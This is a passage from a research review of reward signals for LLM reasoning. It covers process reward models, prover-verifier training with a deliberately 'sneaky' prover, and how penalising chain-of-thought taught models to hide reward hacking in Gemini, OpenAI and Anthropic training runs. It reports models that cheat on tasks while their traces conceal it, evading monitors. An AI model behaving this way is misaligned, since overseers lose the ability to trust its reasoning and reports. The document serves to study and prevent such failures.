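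| Test | Original reward model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| AMC (competition problems) | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Olympiad problems | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AIME | 0% | 0% |

The improvement on GSM8K is substantial and suggests that accepting fewer wrong steps matters when a model can solve some of the problems. Both versions scored zero on AIME, which supports the objection that those problems are too hard for a model of this size. The paper doesn't give the language model's accuracy before training, so the results can't show that either reward improved it, and PRISM may only have reduced it less than the other reward did.

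### Checking the answer and retraining the rater

The process scores that produced better results usually had some protection against exploitation. The simplest protection is to also reward correct answers, as Kim and Yang did with TRACE and Yu and colleagues did with their measures of causal importance and sufficiency.

If developers add a reward for trace quality to the reward for correct answers, as with TRACE, a model that gets all four attempts at a problem wrong will still learn to imitate the best-structured one. A model that is right 3% of the time would get all four wrong on about 89% of problems if its attempts were independent. Multiplying the quality score by 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one avoids this, but gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails.

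Mang and colleagues, who catalogued "miracle steps", trained a model with a judge that scored each solution against a rubric for that problem. This outperformed rewarding only final answers on four mathematics benchmarks and reduced miracle steps by 71%. Unlike a generic preference for orderly reasoning, such a rubric can be used to identify which condition the model ignored.

Another protection is to keep retraining the rater on the model's latest outputs, so that tricks that worked in one round fail in the next. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues combined this with a check on the answer in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They had found that training a model only for right answers to school-level problems could make its solutions harder to check. Their alternative repeated three steps:

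1. Train a small verifier to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. Train a "sneaky" model to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, and use its output to train the next verifier.

As the models' training progressed, people working under time limits became more accurate at judging the helpful model's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky model's. Legibility therefore helped people only when the model was also trained to give right answers. However, the helpful model was less accurate than one trained only to give right answers.

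Retraining the grader matters even more for proofs, because they have no separate answer to check. As the proof-writing model in DeepSeekMath-V2 improved, Shao and colleagues used extra computation to label new proofs that were hard to check, then trained the grader on those labels. They report a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a large amount of computation on each problem. This is the clearest case of a quality rating contributing to strong reasoning, and the rating was a detailed check for mistakes.

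None of these protections makes a trace faithful, since the hinted bakery trace would still earn exactly the same reward as the sound one.

### Penalties that teach models to leave things out

A reward can also change what a trace reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Here, taking a shortcut (also called reward hacking) means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

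*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the training run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

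In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small, was not part of any production model, and was analysed afterwards, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

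The result agrees with a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its trace. With enough training, the model still cheated, but its trace no longer revealed the intention to cheat. Rewarding argument quality might unintentionally have the same effect. "I'll just copy the expected output" is a very weak argument for an answer, so a rater who rewards good arguments would train the model to replace that sentence with a plausible derivation.

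Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of episodes, and this was at least the second such incident at the company.

Misleading traces can also arise when nobody is rating the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models that learned to exploit flaws in their tasks. Some runs included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from departing from the text it would have produced before training. In those runs, the models learned to hack while their traces described genuine attempts to solve the problem. This is probably because the original model would have written about solving the problem,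 so the models could earn the reward with the least penalty by changing the solution and leaving the reasoning much the same.
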